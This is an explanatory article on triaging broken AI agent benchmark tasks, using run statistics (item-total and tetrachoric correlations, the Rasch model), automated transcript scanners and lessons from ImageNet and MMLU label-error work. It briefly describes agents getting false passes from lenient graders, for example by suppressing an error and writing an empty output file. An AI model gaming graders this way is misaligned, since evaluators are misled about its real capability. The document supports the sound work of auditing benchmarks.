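# Finding broken agent tasks with run statistics and automated transcript review

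## What makes an agent task broken, and what triage is for

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring what AI agents can do. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to act in an environment over many steps. When the agent stops, a program grades the result, usually as pass or fail, and the agent's score is the share of tasks it passes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that these scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment.

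Some tasks are broken, meaning that the grade does not show whether the agent did the work. People can find them by reading the tasks and watching agents attempt them, but this is slow. Two other methods take less human time. One uses run statistics, which are numbers computed from many agents' attempts, such as the pass rate on each task. The other uses language models to read the task files or the records of what agents did. It is still unclear how much human review these methods can replace.

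### The four parts of a task

A typical agent task consists of an instruction, an environment, a grader and a reference solution, which is the author's own worked answer.

In an invented example, a small script, totals.py, adds up a household's expenses by month but crashes when a row has no amount. The instruction is to make the script count a missing amount as zero and write the monthly totals to a file, totals.csv. The environment is a container (a sealed-off virtual computer) with Python, the script and a list of 400 expenses. The reference solution is the task author's three-line fix. The grader, a test the agent never sees, runs the repaired script on a second list of expenses and compares the twelve monthly totals with expected totals that the author got by running the reference solution.

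An agent trying this task opens the script, runs it and hits the crash. It finds the line that turns each cell into a number, changes it, runs the script again and stops. The grader runs the script on the second list, all twelve totals match, and the agent passes. This is one run, and its transcript is the full record, including the messages, tool calls, outputs and any visible reasoning.

Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro work in much the same way, with tasks taken from real changes to open-source software. Their reference solutions are also called gold patches.

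### One fault in each part

Suppose the expected totals label months as "2025-03", but the task's author forgot to specify that format in the instruction. An agent that does the work correctly but writes "March 2025" fails, which is a false rejection. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published papers. One question asks for the colour of a line in a plot. The expected answer is "blue", and "light blue" fails.

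A fault in the environment can make the task impossible. For example, if the container's disk is read-only, even a correctly fixed script can't write totals.csv. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to search a project's history with git, in a container that has neither git nor the history.

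Graders can also be too lenient. If the hidden test checks only that the script finishes and that totals.csv exists, an agent can get a false pass by suppressing the error and writing an empty file. In a well-known case from TAU-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, a customer asks for a refund on a ticket that turns out to be non-refundable, so the right response is to check and then refuse. Kang (2025) reported in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* that an agent that does nothing also passes this task.

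Finally, the reference solution may be wrong. If the author's fix also skips negative amounts, which are refunds, the expected totals will be too high. Every agent that handles refunds properly will then fail, and an agent that repeats the author's mistake will pass. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar fault that several rounds of expert review had missed. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific data-analysis tasks, the instruction names one file of heart recordings, but the reference solution reads a different one.

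Tu and colleagues suggest that expert task authors miss such faults because they anchor on their own solution and take its hidden choices for granted. The faults are also easy to miss because they lie in a mismatch between files, and each file can look fine by itself. This also means that the choice of which part to blame is partly a convention. For example, the author could fix the month-label problem by naming the format in the instruction or by making the grader accept both formats. Tu and colleagues sort faults by the same four parts, and they assign a fault to the instruction when it could belong to either the instruction or the reference solution.

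*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) defines an evaluation as rigorous if and only if it has both task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the target capability. Outcome validity means that the agent gets a positive result if and only if it succeeds at the task. False rejections and false passes break outcome validity. An impossible task breaks task validity, because its "fail" is accurate only in that the agent did not complete the task, and every agent gets the same result regardless of capability.

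### Why people cannot read everything

The number of transcripts is tasks times models times repeats. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a fairly modest case in which nine models attempted each of 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. Many of them ran to more than 10,000 words. At 10,000 words each and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 4,300 hours to read them all, or two years of full-time reading.

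Larger evaluations are even harder to review by hand. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) covers 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, with 2.5 billion tokens (word pieces) of model calls, or about 115,000 tokens per run.

Reading only the tasks and skipping the transcripts is less work, but still a lot. Bercovich (2026) writes in *Good Benchmarks*, from experience with the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, that some tasks contain hundreds of files and that some took an author and a reviewer well over forty hours.

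Random sampling is a useful check on a benchmark as a whole, but if the sample turns up faults, reviewers still don't know where the rest are. Mohl and colleagues calculate that if reviewers who catch 80% of faults read about 75 random transcripts and find none, they can rule out a fault rate of 5% or more. (At a 5% rate, the chance of finding none is (1 − 0.05 × 0.8)^75, a little under 5%.)

### Triage, precision and recall

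Triage is cheap sorting of tasks into suspect and not suspect, so that the expensive review goes to the suspects. Two numbers describe how well it works. Precision is the share of flagged tasks that are really broken, and recall is the share of really broken tasks that get a flag. Here is an invented benchmark of 100 tasks, 20 of them broken:

| | Broken | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
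| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is 15/25, or 60%, and recall is 15/20, or 75%. Reviewers who check the 25 flagged tasks find 15 broken ones, compared with about five if they had picked 25 tasks at random. The five broken tasks that were not flagged stay in the benchmark.

Many methods produce a ranking instead of a yes or no, so precision and recall depend on how far down the list the reviewers get. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) uses TP(k) for the number of faulty questions that experts confirm among the top k, and R for the number of faulty questions in the whole benchmark. Precision at k is TP(k)/k. Recall, which the paper calls sensitivity, is TP(k)/R.

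Precision also depends on how common broken tasks are. Suppose the same method, still with 75% recall and still flagging one sound task in eight, is used on a cleaner benchmark with only four broken tasks in 100. It flags three of the four broken tasks and 12 of the 96 sound ones, so precision falls to 20%. A precision figure from one benchmark therefore doesn't apply to another with a different share of broken tasks.

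Recall is harder to measure because someone has to search the unflagged tasks for broken ones the method missed. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed faulty transcripts for a usable estimate. If one transcript in ten is faulty, people have to screen about 1,000 to find that many.

### Flagging, confirming, deciding

A flag marks a suspected fault. Confirming the fault and deciding what to do about it are separate steps, so a count of flags is not a count of confirmed faults. For example, Wang and colleagues ran an automated auditor over 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and report major issues in 25.7% of them. That figure counts the auditor's findings, and people checked only a sample of those.

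Confirming that a task is broken requires knowing what its author intended. Mohl and colleagues used scanners, which are language models each prompted to look for one kind of fault in a transcript and cite the evidence. The scanners flagged many CORE-Bench runs in which Python packages were missing, but CORE-Bench leaves those packages out on purpose because setting up the software is part of the task.

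Once a fault is certain, the maintainers can repair the task or remove it. For the month labels, Bercovich would probably change the instruction, since graders are the hard part to get right. A repair can make a task impossible, so Bercovich also advises running the normal solution again after closing a loophole. A repaired task may also be very easy, if the fault was all that made it hard. The Terminal-Bench 2 maintainers proposed fixes to 22 tasks, while OpenAI abandoned a whole benchmark, as it explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

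### Four signals

Four signals can suggest that a task is broken. Each can also appear when a task works properly, so the suspicion still needs to be confirmed.

1. No strong agent passes. The read-only disk would show up this way, and so would the unstated month format if no agent happened to guess it. The signal points to impossible tasks and false rejections. A task that is simply very hard produces the same pass rate of zero.

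2. Weak agents pass, or runs pass after very few steps. This points to false passes, from a lenient grader or from an answer left lying in the environment. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend pulling out successful runs that are suspiciously short, and cases where a model solves much harder tasks while failing easier ones. UK AISI checked its transcripts for runs with fewer than two messages from the model, which would have meant a lucky guess or broken grading, and found none. Contamination, where a model met the task or its solution in training, can leave the same pattern even if the grader is fine.

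3. Models agree with each other against the answer key. If ten agents get the same total for March and the key has another, the reference solution may be wrong, or it may follow a convention that the author never wrote down. Bercovich calls this kind of convergence "usually fishy", though sometimes fine. Models can also share a mistake.

4. A model reader finds a fault. The reader may be a scanner that goes through transcripts, or it may do a file audit, which checks the instruction, environment, grader and reference solution without any runs. In principle this can reveal every kind of fault, including those that leave the pass rate looking ordinary. Mohl and colleagues built scanners for four problems: access to the answer, failing tools, answers that are easy to guess, and ambiguous answer formats. Scanners miss whatever leaves no trace in the transcript, such as many errors in the scoring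 code. A file audit covers the scoring code, but Wang and colleagues found that some faults appear only when an agent runs. And a model reader can be wrong, as with the missing packages.

### Three views

Researchers differ on which of these signals to trust and who should act on them. Truong and colleagues start from run statistics. They use existing scores to find questions with odd results compared with the rest, then send those questions to experts. The computation takes about a minute for a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

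Others would have language models read the transcripts, because a single transcript can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, as Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* notes. Tu and colleagues have models compare the parts of a task with one another before any agent attempts it.

Bercovich thinks AI is very good at reviewing tasks but would keep people as the judges, because a human still has to look at the run and identify the mistake. For Bercovich, the right reviewer is someone who could solve the task and has built a task before.

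## What label-error detection in ImageNet and MMLU showed

People were looking for faults in benchmarks well before agent tasks existed, and the best-known work is on ImageNet and MMLU. ImageNet is a collection of photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels such as "school bus" or "pier", and a classifier scores a point when its top guess matches the label. MMLU is a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For ImageNet, researchers used models to flag labels that looked wrong and had people confirm the errors. For MMLU, experts checked a random sample of questions, and researchers then tested whether language models could find the same errors. Truong and colleagues cite studies of both as earlier work on faulty benchmarks.

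Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2024, so its figures on how well models detect errors are old. Its findings about labels and reviewers have held up better.

### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, described a way to find wrong labels from just the labels themselves and a classifier's predictions. It works like this:

1. Get the classifier's probability for every class on every example, using a classifier that did not train on that example. (For instance, split the data into four parts, train on three, predict on the fourth, and rotate.) Otherwise the classifier could simply have memorised the wrong label.
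2. Set a threshold for each class. The threshold for class j is the average probability of j over all the examples with label j.
3. Build a table of given labels against estimated true labels. An example counts as truly j if its probability for j reaches j's threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, the most probable of those classes wins, and if it reaches none, the example stays out of the count. Then scale each row up to the number of examples with that label. The cells where the two labels differ give the estimated number of errors.
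4. Rank the examples by margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. If the table estimates 14 errors, the 14 examples with the lowest margins are the suspects.

Here is an invented example with two classes. There are 100 photos, 60 labelled "dog" and 40 labelled "fox". The classifier gives "dog" an average probability of 0.8 on the photos labelled "dog", and "fox" an average of 0.6 on those labelled "fox", so these are the thresholds. Counting gives:

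| | Counted as dog | Counted as fox | Not counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled dog | 36 | 4 | 20 | 60 |
| Labelled fox | 6 | 24 | 10 | 40 |

The count included only 40 of the 60 photos labelled "dog", so multiplying that row by 1.5 gives 54 dogs and 6 foxes. Multiplying the "fox" row by 4/3 gives 8 dogs and 32 foxes. The 6 foxes labelled "dog" and 8 dogs labelled "fox" make an estimated 14 wrong labels. A photo labelled "fox" with a probability of 0.9 for "dog" has a margin of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which puts it near the top of the list for review.

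The thresholds account for classifiers being more confident about some classes than others. If a photo is labelled "fox" and the classifier's top guess is "dog" with a probability of 0.7, going by the top guess alone would count the label as an error. The table doesn't, because this classifier usually gives dogs a probability higher than 0.7.

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. A leopard photo is more likely to be mislabelled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but every leopard photo has the same chance of each mistake. The paper proves that if this holds and the predicted probabilities are not too far off, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. However, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, a 2021 paper, reports that on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the errors flagged by confident learning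 did not closely match the ones people recognised.

### Ten test sets

Two years later, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reported a large trial of confident learning on ten popular datasets, six of images, three of text and one of audio. Paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, then checked the examples it flagged. Five workers reviewed each example and chose the given label, the classifier's label, both or neither. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers accepted the given label. For two very large datasets, the workers checked only a sample.

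On average across the datasets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. The average hides a wide spread, as these five datasets show:

| Dataset | Flagged | Confirmed | Precision | Errors in whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55% | 2.90% |
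| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 82 | 88% | 1.09% |

Precision tends to fall when errors are rare, but error rates can't fully explain the differences here. Precision is twice as high on ImageNet as on CIFAR-100, though their error rates are nearly the same. Some false alarms came from unusual pictures, such as an airplane photographed from inside its cockpit.

Having workers check the labels cost only $1,623 in total, at about five seconds per look. The average error rate of 3.3% is a lower bound because the workers checked only the examples that confident learning had flagged.

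For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues also had experts review unflagged images. The experts reviewed 1,934 images, one flagged and one unflagged from each class where possible, at 67 seconds per image. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones, so flagged images were 2.6 times as likely to be wrong. But about 89% of ImageNet was unflagged, and counting the errors there raised the estimated error rate for the whole set from 6% to about 20%. Recall was therefore between a quarter and a third.

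That recall figure makes the method look worse than it was, because in more than half of the errors in unflagged images, the given label was right and another label also fitted. If only errors with a clear replacement label are counted, recall is about 40%. By either count, the method missed more errors than it found, which only the expert review revealed.

Correcting or removing the label errors that the workers had confirmed left the ranking of 34 published ImageNet classifiers essentially unchanged. But the ranking flipped on just the 1,428 images for which the workers agreed on a new label. NASNet-large, a big model, was first by the old labels and 29th by the new ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that bigger models had learned the pattern of the labelling mistakes. Part of the flip may come from the choice of images, because a ResNet-50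 flagged them and each new label was that model's own prediction, which probably favours similar models.

### Relabelling ImageNet

In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues gave ImageNet new labels instead of only looking for bad ones. They traced many of the problems to how ImageNet's makers had collected the original labels. The makers searched the web for a class name, then asked people whether each picture showed that class. People shown only one proposed label tend to accept it if it is plausible, so a feather boa was labeled "quill".

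Beyer and colleagues used models to propose alternative labels. They started with 19 models and kept six whose proposals covered 97% of the labels that five experts had given to a set of 256 images. Only 28% of the proposals were right, which was acceptable because the aim was to give people a short list to choose from. Where all the models' predictions matched the original label, Beyer and colleagues kept it without review, which cut the number of images to review from 50,000 to 24,889. For each remaining image, five raters judged the proposed labels and the original. The final set had 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The other 3,163 images were dropped because no label survived.

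The original labels scored 90.0% against the new ones. The two best single models scored about 90.5%, so by 2020 their predictions agreed with the raters slightly better than the original labels did. The top scorer, Noisy Student, wasn't one of the models that helped propose the new labels, so its score doesn't just reflect a role in choosing them.

The new labels also showed that some recent progress came from models getting better at predicting ImageNet's quirks. Photos labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor and a keyboard. A model that picked among the valid labels at random would match ImageNet's original label about 30% of the time, but two of the top models matched it 71% of the time.

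In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed one strong model's mistakes by hand. They used 20,000 images for which earlier reviewers had recorded multiple valid labels, and the model still made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five first reviewed the mistakes no earlier reviewer had judged, discussing every image on which they disagreed, and then reviewed the rest. They found that 298 of the 676 (44%) were not clear mistakes, because the model was right, the case was unclear or the label was bad. The panel also reviewed 198 new predictions from a second model and found that 92 (46%) were correct or involved a bad label.

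Some of these took careful investigation. In one case the model had predicted a taxi, and the only visible hint was that the car was yellow. The reviewers recognised a bridge in the background, worked out the city, searched for its taxis and found the same car model and licence plate design, confirming that the car was a taxi. In a fair number of cases only one panelist found the deciding evidence, which a quick majority vote would have missed.

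A person who knew the classes would find about 40% of the models' remaining 378 mistakes obviously wrong.

Both projects would miss a wrong label that every model also predicts, because no prediction looks like a mistake and so nobody reviews the image. Vasudevan and colleagues point out this limitation in their own project.

Most recently, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 images from scratch in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They estimated that about 12% of the labels are wrong, and found that a third of the images have more than one valid label and 3.8% have none. The estimates of 6%, 12% and 20% for the same images differ because they come from different searches and use different definitions. The 20%, for example, includes images where the original label is right but incomplete.

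Volkov and colleagues had expected to write the rules first and then apply them, but their seven trained annotators kept finding new cases, such as whether a toy gun is a gun, and the rules changed repeatedly. The annotators also had help from models. An earlier case study by the same group looked at difficult images where the language model GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators. The annotators accepted the model's answer or worked it into their own about half the time, and were right in the remaining cases. The group concludes that people and models together do better than either alone.

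### MMLU-Redux

A multiple-choice question has more parts than a photo label, so more can go wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The resulting set of 5,700 questions is called MMLU-Redux. The experts checked whether each question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether that option matched the answer key. They found the original source where possible.

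An estimated 6.49% of MMLU questions have an error. This estimate weights each subject's error rate by its number of questions, so professional law, with 1,534 questions, counts about nine times as much as virology, with 166. Virology had by far the highest error rate, with errors in 57 of the 100 questions checked.

Broken down by type:

| Fault | Share of all MMLU questions |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% |
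| More than one correct answer | 1.54% |
| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42% |
| No correct answer | 0.62% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% |

Only about a fifth of the faults are wrong answer keys. A typical unclear question, from econometrics, refers to "equation 16" without including it. The experts didn't always agree on what counts as a fault. Gema and colleagues measured agreement among three annotators with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On whether a question had an error, kappa was 1.0 for formal logic but only 0.67 for virology and 0.64 for human sexuality.

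Removing the faulty questions changed some rankings a lot. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B went from 16th to joint first. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 43 virology questions remained and a single question separates first place (0.93) from fifth (0.91).

Gema and colleagues also tested whether language models could find the errors. They gave four models the question, the options and the answer key, asked for a verdict of "ok" or "not ok", and compared the verdicts with the experts'. Claude 3 Opus got the best results when it was also given relevant passages from Wikipedia or the web. With the web passages, recall reached 84%, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 28%. Precision was therefore roughly 17%, or about five false alarms for every real error the model flagged. Without the passages, the same model's best recall was 49%.

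The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are little evidence of what current models can do. The test method is still useful because the human labels made it possible to measure recall as well as precision.

### What carries over to agent tasks

The same division of labour applies to agent tasks, with a model flagging suspects and people confirming them. Flagging made label review much less work, but people had to check the flags because around half, and sometimes far more, were false alarms. The ImageNet results are also a good reason to check some unflagged tasks, since only a check of unflagged images revealed that most of the errors were still there. Agent task review probably has the same blind spot. If a grader is so lenient that every agent passes, a review that looks only at failures will miss it.

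Confident learning can't be applied directly to agent benchmarks. It needs many examples of each class because its thresholds are averages over a class, and an agent benchmark has no such classes, only a pass or a fail on each task. Any statistical method for agent tasks has to use other information, such as the pattern of passes and failures across many models.

Confirming a fault in an agent task also takes different work from confirming a wrong image label. A photo label is one field, and a worker can compare it with the picture in five seconds. In the expenses example, where the month format is unstated, no single field is wrong because the fault is a mismatch between the instruction and the grader. MMLU falls between these cases, since most of its faults are outside the answer key. Truong and colleagues note that grading faults take more work to find than faults in a question or its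 key, because reviewers have to check what the models answered. For an agent task, that can mean reading a long transcript and perhaps running the environment.

Repairing an agent task also takes more work than correcting a label. Beyer and colleagues could score old predictions against their new labels because the photos had not changed. If a maintainer rewrites an agent task's instruction, the old runs were attempts at a different task, so the maintainer has to run the agents again.

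## The case for starting from run statistics

The runs needed to look for broken tasks usually exist already. The maintainers of SWE-bench publish a pass or fail for each submission on each task. For SWE-bench Verified alone, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used these published results to cover 134 submissions on 500 tasks, without running any models. One run of this benchmark costs $350 to $500 on average, according to *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026). Repeating all 134 would cost roughly $47,000 to $67,000, while the published results are free and take minutes to analyse.

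Flags from run statistics also don't depend on a reader's opinion. A person or a language model reading a task has to think of the ways it might go wrong, whereas statistics can pick up a fault that nobody thought of, as long as it affects which agents pass. For example, Truong and colleagues flagged questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and experts who reviewed them found 16 faulty ones that an earlier revision of the benchmark had missed.

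### The response matrix

The starting point is a response matrix, a table with a row for each agent and a column for each task, where 1 means a pass and 0 a fail. In this invented example, six agents have tried tasks A, B and C as well as ten other tasks:

| Agent | Score on the ten other tasks | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
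| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Task A's results are as expected, since the three best agents pass it. Task B's results look odd because only the two worst agents pass it. Task C may be broken or just hard.

### Why sound tasks should correlate

Truong and colleagues start from the common practice of ranking models by total score. This makes sense if knowing which tasks an agent passed adds no information about its ability beyond how many it passed. They also assume that among agents of equal ability, passing one task doesn't make passing another more likely.

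These assumptions lead to a specific formula. Suppose two agents have the same results except that one passed task A and failed task B, and the other did the reverse. Their totals are equal, so this difference can't carry any information about ability. That is only possible if the odds of passing A, divided by the odds of passing B, are the same for weak and strong agents. If this holds for every pair of tasks, a single number, its difficulty, describes each task:

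P(pass) = sigmoid(ability − difficulty), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

This is the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. For example, an agent with ability 1 has a 73% chance of success on a task of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on a task of difficulty 2. An agent with ability 3 has chances of 95% and 73% on the same tasks. For both agents, the odds of success are 7.4 times as high on the easier task.

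Under the Rasch model, a stronger agent is more likely to pass any given task. Agents that pass one task therefore tend to be stronger and to pass the others too, so each task should correlate positively with every other task and with the total score. If a task has a negative correlation, either it arose by chance or the task doesn't fit the model's assumptions, possibly because the task is faulty.

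The conclusion about positive correlations holds if one underlying ability improves the chance of passing every task, even if that ability matters more for some tasks than for others. It doesn't require the full Rasch model.

### Three statistics

The simplest check is the item-total correlation ("item" is the testing term for a question or task). If X is the column of results for a task and S is the column of total scores, it is

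r = Cov(X, S) / (SD(X) × SD(S))

A task correlates with itself, so the total often excludes it, as in the table above. The six scores there average 5.5. The formula gives 7.5/√(1.5 × 41.5) = 0.95 for task A and −6/√(1.33 × 41.5) = −0.81 for task B. Task C has no variation, so its correlation is 0/0, which is undefined. If the total included task B, the task's correlation would be −0.73, which makes it look a little better than it should. This distortion shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

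The tetrachoric correlation compares two tasks at a time. It assumes that each pass or fail reflects a hidden, continuous level of performance, that a model passes when its level is above some threshold, and that the levels on the two tasks follow a joint normal distribution. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between these levels that would produce the observed counts. Suppose 80 models try two tasks, and 30 pass both, 10 pass only the first, 10 pass only the second and 30 fail both. The ordinary correlation between the results is 0.50, but the tetrachoric correlation is 0.71, because it allows for the information lost by recording only pass or fail. It has the same sign as ad − bc, where a models pass both tasks, d fail both, and b and c pass only the first and only the second. A task's score is its average tetrachoric correlation with all the other tasks.

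The scalability coefficient also uses every pair. For task j, up to a constant factor, it is

Z_j = Σ Cov(X_j, X_k) / √(Σ Var(X_j) Var(X_k))

where both sums run over all the other tasks k. In words, this is how much the task's results move together with the others', relative to how much they would by chance if the tasks were unrelated. Truong and colleagues treat a negative value as suspect. The top of the fraction equals the covariance between the task and the total of the other tasks, so this coefficient always has the same sign as the item-total correlation with the task left out.

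### Results on nine benchmarks

Truong and colleagues tried this on nine benchmarks from HELM, a public leaderboard, with results from 40 to 91 models on each. In all nine, models answer questions or prompts directly and don't act in an environment. The benchmarks include GSM8K, several parts of MMLU, medical and Thai exams, and the safety benchmark AIR-Bench. For each benchmark, reviewers checked the 50 questions that looked worst by tetrachoric correlation. On the benchmark with the highest precision, 84% of the 50 were faulty.

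Some faults are hard to see from the question and the answer key. On one GSM8K question, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In one Thai question, the right answer was missing from the options, probably because software had misread the Thai numeral seven as a three. An AIR-Bench prompt asks for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" is slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds got better safety scores, the kind of reversal that produces a negative correlation.

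GSM8K also allowed a test of recall because the earlier revision had marked 88 of its 997 questions as bad. The three statistics found these questions faster than two simpler measures of disagreement among models. They found many near the top of their lists but fewer further down, and each missed some that another caught.

The 84% is the best of nine results, and bad questions can be common anyway. Truong and colleagues found about 30 invalid questions among the first 100 in GSM8K, 28 of them because of the grader. (The 88 marked questions are a smaller share because the earlier revision didn't count grading faults.) If the rest of the benchmark is similar, 50 random questions would include about 15 bad ones.

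Truong and colleagues also used those 100 questions to test a language model, OpenAI's o1 from 2024, as a first-pass reviewer. They gave it each question with the answer key and several models' answers, and asked it to judge whether the question was valid and give a short reason for a person to check. Its precision was 98%, but they don't report its recall. They used the first 100 questions instead of the ones the statistics had flagged, so they didn't test the two methods together.

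Precision rose when the set included more models and when the models came from more organisations. Adding larger and newer models also helped. The paper recommends using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations and updating the set every quarter.

### A newer coefficient

Two of the same researchers later co-wrote *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026), which proposes a statistic meant to work with fewer models, the signed isotonic R². For each pair of tasks, it fits a curve that never changes direction to predict the results on one task from those on the other. R² is the share of the variation that the curve explains, with a minus sign if the two sets of results tend to move in opposite directions. A task's score is its average signed R² with all the other tasks.

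With pass-or-fail results, this amounts to squaring the ordinary correlation and keeping its sign, so 0.5 becomes 0.25 and −0.1 becomes −0.01. Squaring shrinks weak correlations the most proportionally, which probably helps when there are few models and many of the weak correlations are noise. The coefficient also works with partial credit.

Hardy and colleagues compared statistics by calculating how often each one ranks a randomly chosen bad question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. A random ranking would score 0.5.

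| Statistic | MMLU high school maths | GSM8K | Five other MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Average ordinary correlation | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Average tetrachoric correlation | 0.765 | 0.872 | 0.866 |
| Item-total correlation, task left out | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Scalability coefficient | 0.788 | 0.871 | 0.871 |

The new coefficient is clearly better than the three older statistics on high school maths, but it performs almost the same as them on the other two benchmarks. The ordinary correlation does nearly as well as the new coefficient on all three benchmarks.

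When Hardy and colleagues tested smaller samples of 50 models and 200 questions, the signed isotonic R² had the best average rank among more than a hundred statistics. It also came first among the pairwise statistics across 5,600 resamples of 8 to 512 questions. Computing it along with many other statistics took 4 to 22 seconds per benchmark, while computing the tetrachoric correlations alone took 8 to 191 seconds.

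The scores in the table are probably somewhat too high for all of these statistics, because some of the labels come from the review by Truong and colleagues, who checked questions that a statistic had already flagged. A bad question that no statistic flagged may never have been reviewed, and would then count as good.

### Do agents have a single ability?

These tests all used questions with fixed answers, so it is less clear how well the statistics work on agent tasks. One worry is that an agent benchmark can mix several skills, such as debugging, searching the web and dealing with customers, while the argument for positive correlations assumes that a benchmark measures one ability.

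Testing several skills in one benchmark isn't necessarily a problem. Truong and colleagues show that correlations stay positive, at least approximately, if agents good at one skill tend to be good at the others and no skill makes any task harder. Problems arise when a trait that helps on most tasks hurts on a few. For example, if most tasks in a customer-service benchmark reward persistence but a few require the agent to refuse, persistent agents might fail those few more often, and a sound refusal task would look broken.

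The evidence so far suggests that coding agents come close to having a single ability. Ge and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to four coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Given one successful run and one failed run, the model assigned a higher chance of success to the successful run 92% to 95% of the time. Those figures come from runs used to fit the model, but a version of it did about as well (94%) on SWE-bench Verified runs that weren't used in fitting. Liu and colleagues found another sign of a single ability when they compared pairs of leading SWE-bench Verified submissions. The stronger submission typically solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solved, compared with the 77% expected from their scores alone.

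Even when the overall fit is good, a few sound tasks may need an unusual skill. A good fit also doesn't justify pooling very different benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports weak or negative correlations between capability and safety benchmarks, so putting both kinds of task into one matrix could flag many sound tasks. In such cases, Hardy and colleagues recommend computing the statistics separately for each topic. That avoids the false alarms but leaves fewer tasks in each group.

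### Few agents and few tasks

A more serious problem is that most agent evaluations don't cover as many as 60 to 80 models. The evaluations by Kapoor and colleagues and by UK AISI each covered nine. *CWE-bench* (2026), a security benchmark with 250 tasks, has results from 11 agents.

With so few agents, chance produces many false alarms. Suppose a sound task has a true correlation of 0.3 with the rest of the benchmark. By a standard approximation, its measured correlation will be negative about 20% of the time with ten agents, but less than 1% of the time with 70. Testing ten agents on 100 such tasks would therefore produce about 20 false alarms. Repeated runs help a little. Each CWE-bench agent tried every task four times, which gives a better estimate of that agent's pass rate, but there are still only 11 agents to compare.

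In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) measured how precision falls as models are removed, using results from 114 models on about 21,000 multiple-choice and preference questions. For each question, they fitted one curve in which the strongest models are nearly certain to match the answer key and another in which they are nearly certain not to. They treated questions that fit the second curve better as suspects. Judged against labels from GPT-5.4, precision among the top 100 suspects was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

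The 71% precision with seven models may not carry over to agent benchmarks, because it was measured on only the 100 most suspect questions, the most extreme half a percent. An agent benchmark may have fewer than 100 tasks in total, so reviewers would soon be looking at much weaker suspects. With seven models, counting how many models missed each question was also slightly more precise (75%) than fitting curves.

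With few tasks, the total score is also a rougher measure of ability. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which has 84 tasks in a game engine, estimates how sharply the chance of passing each task rises with ability. The highest estimate is 13, with a 95% interval from 5 to 23. Only seven tasks have an interval entirely above the benchmark's median.

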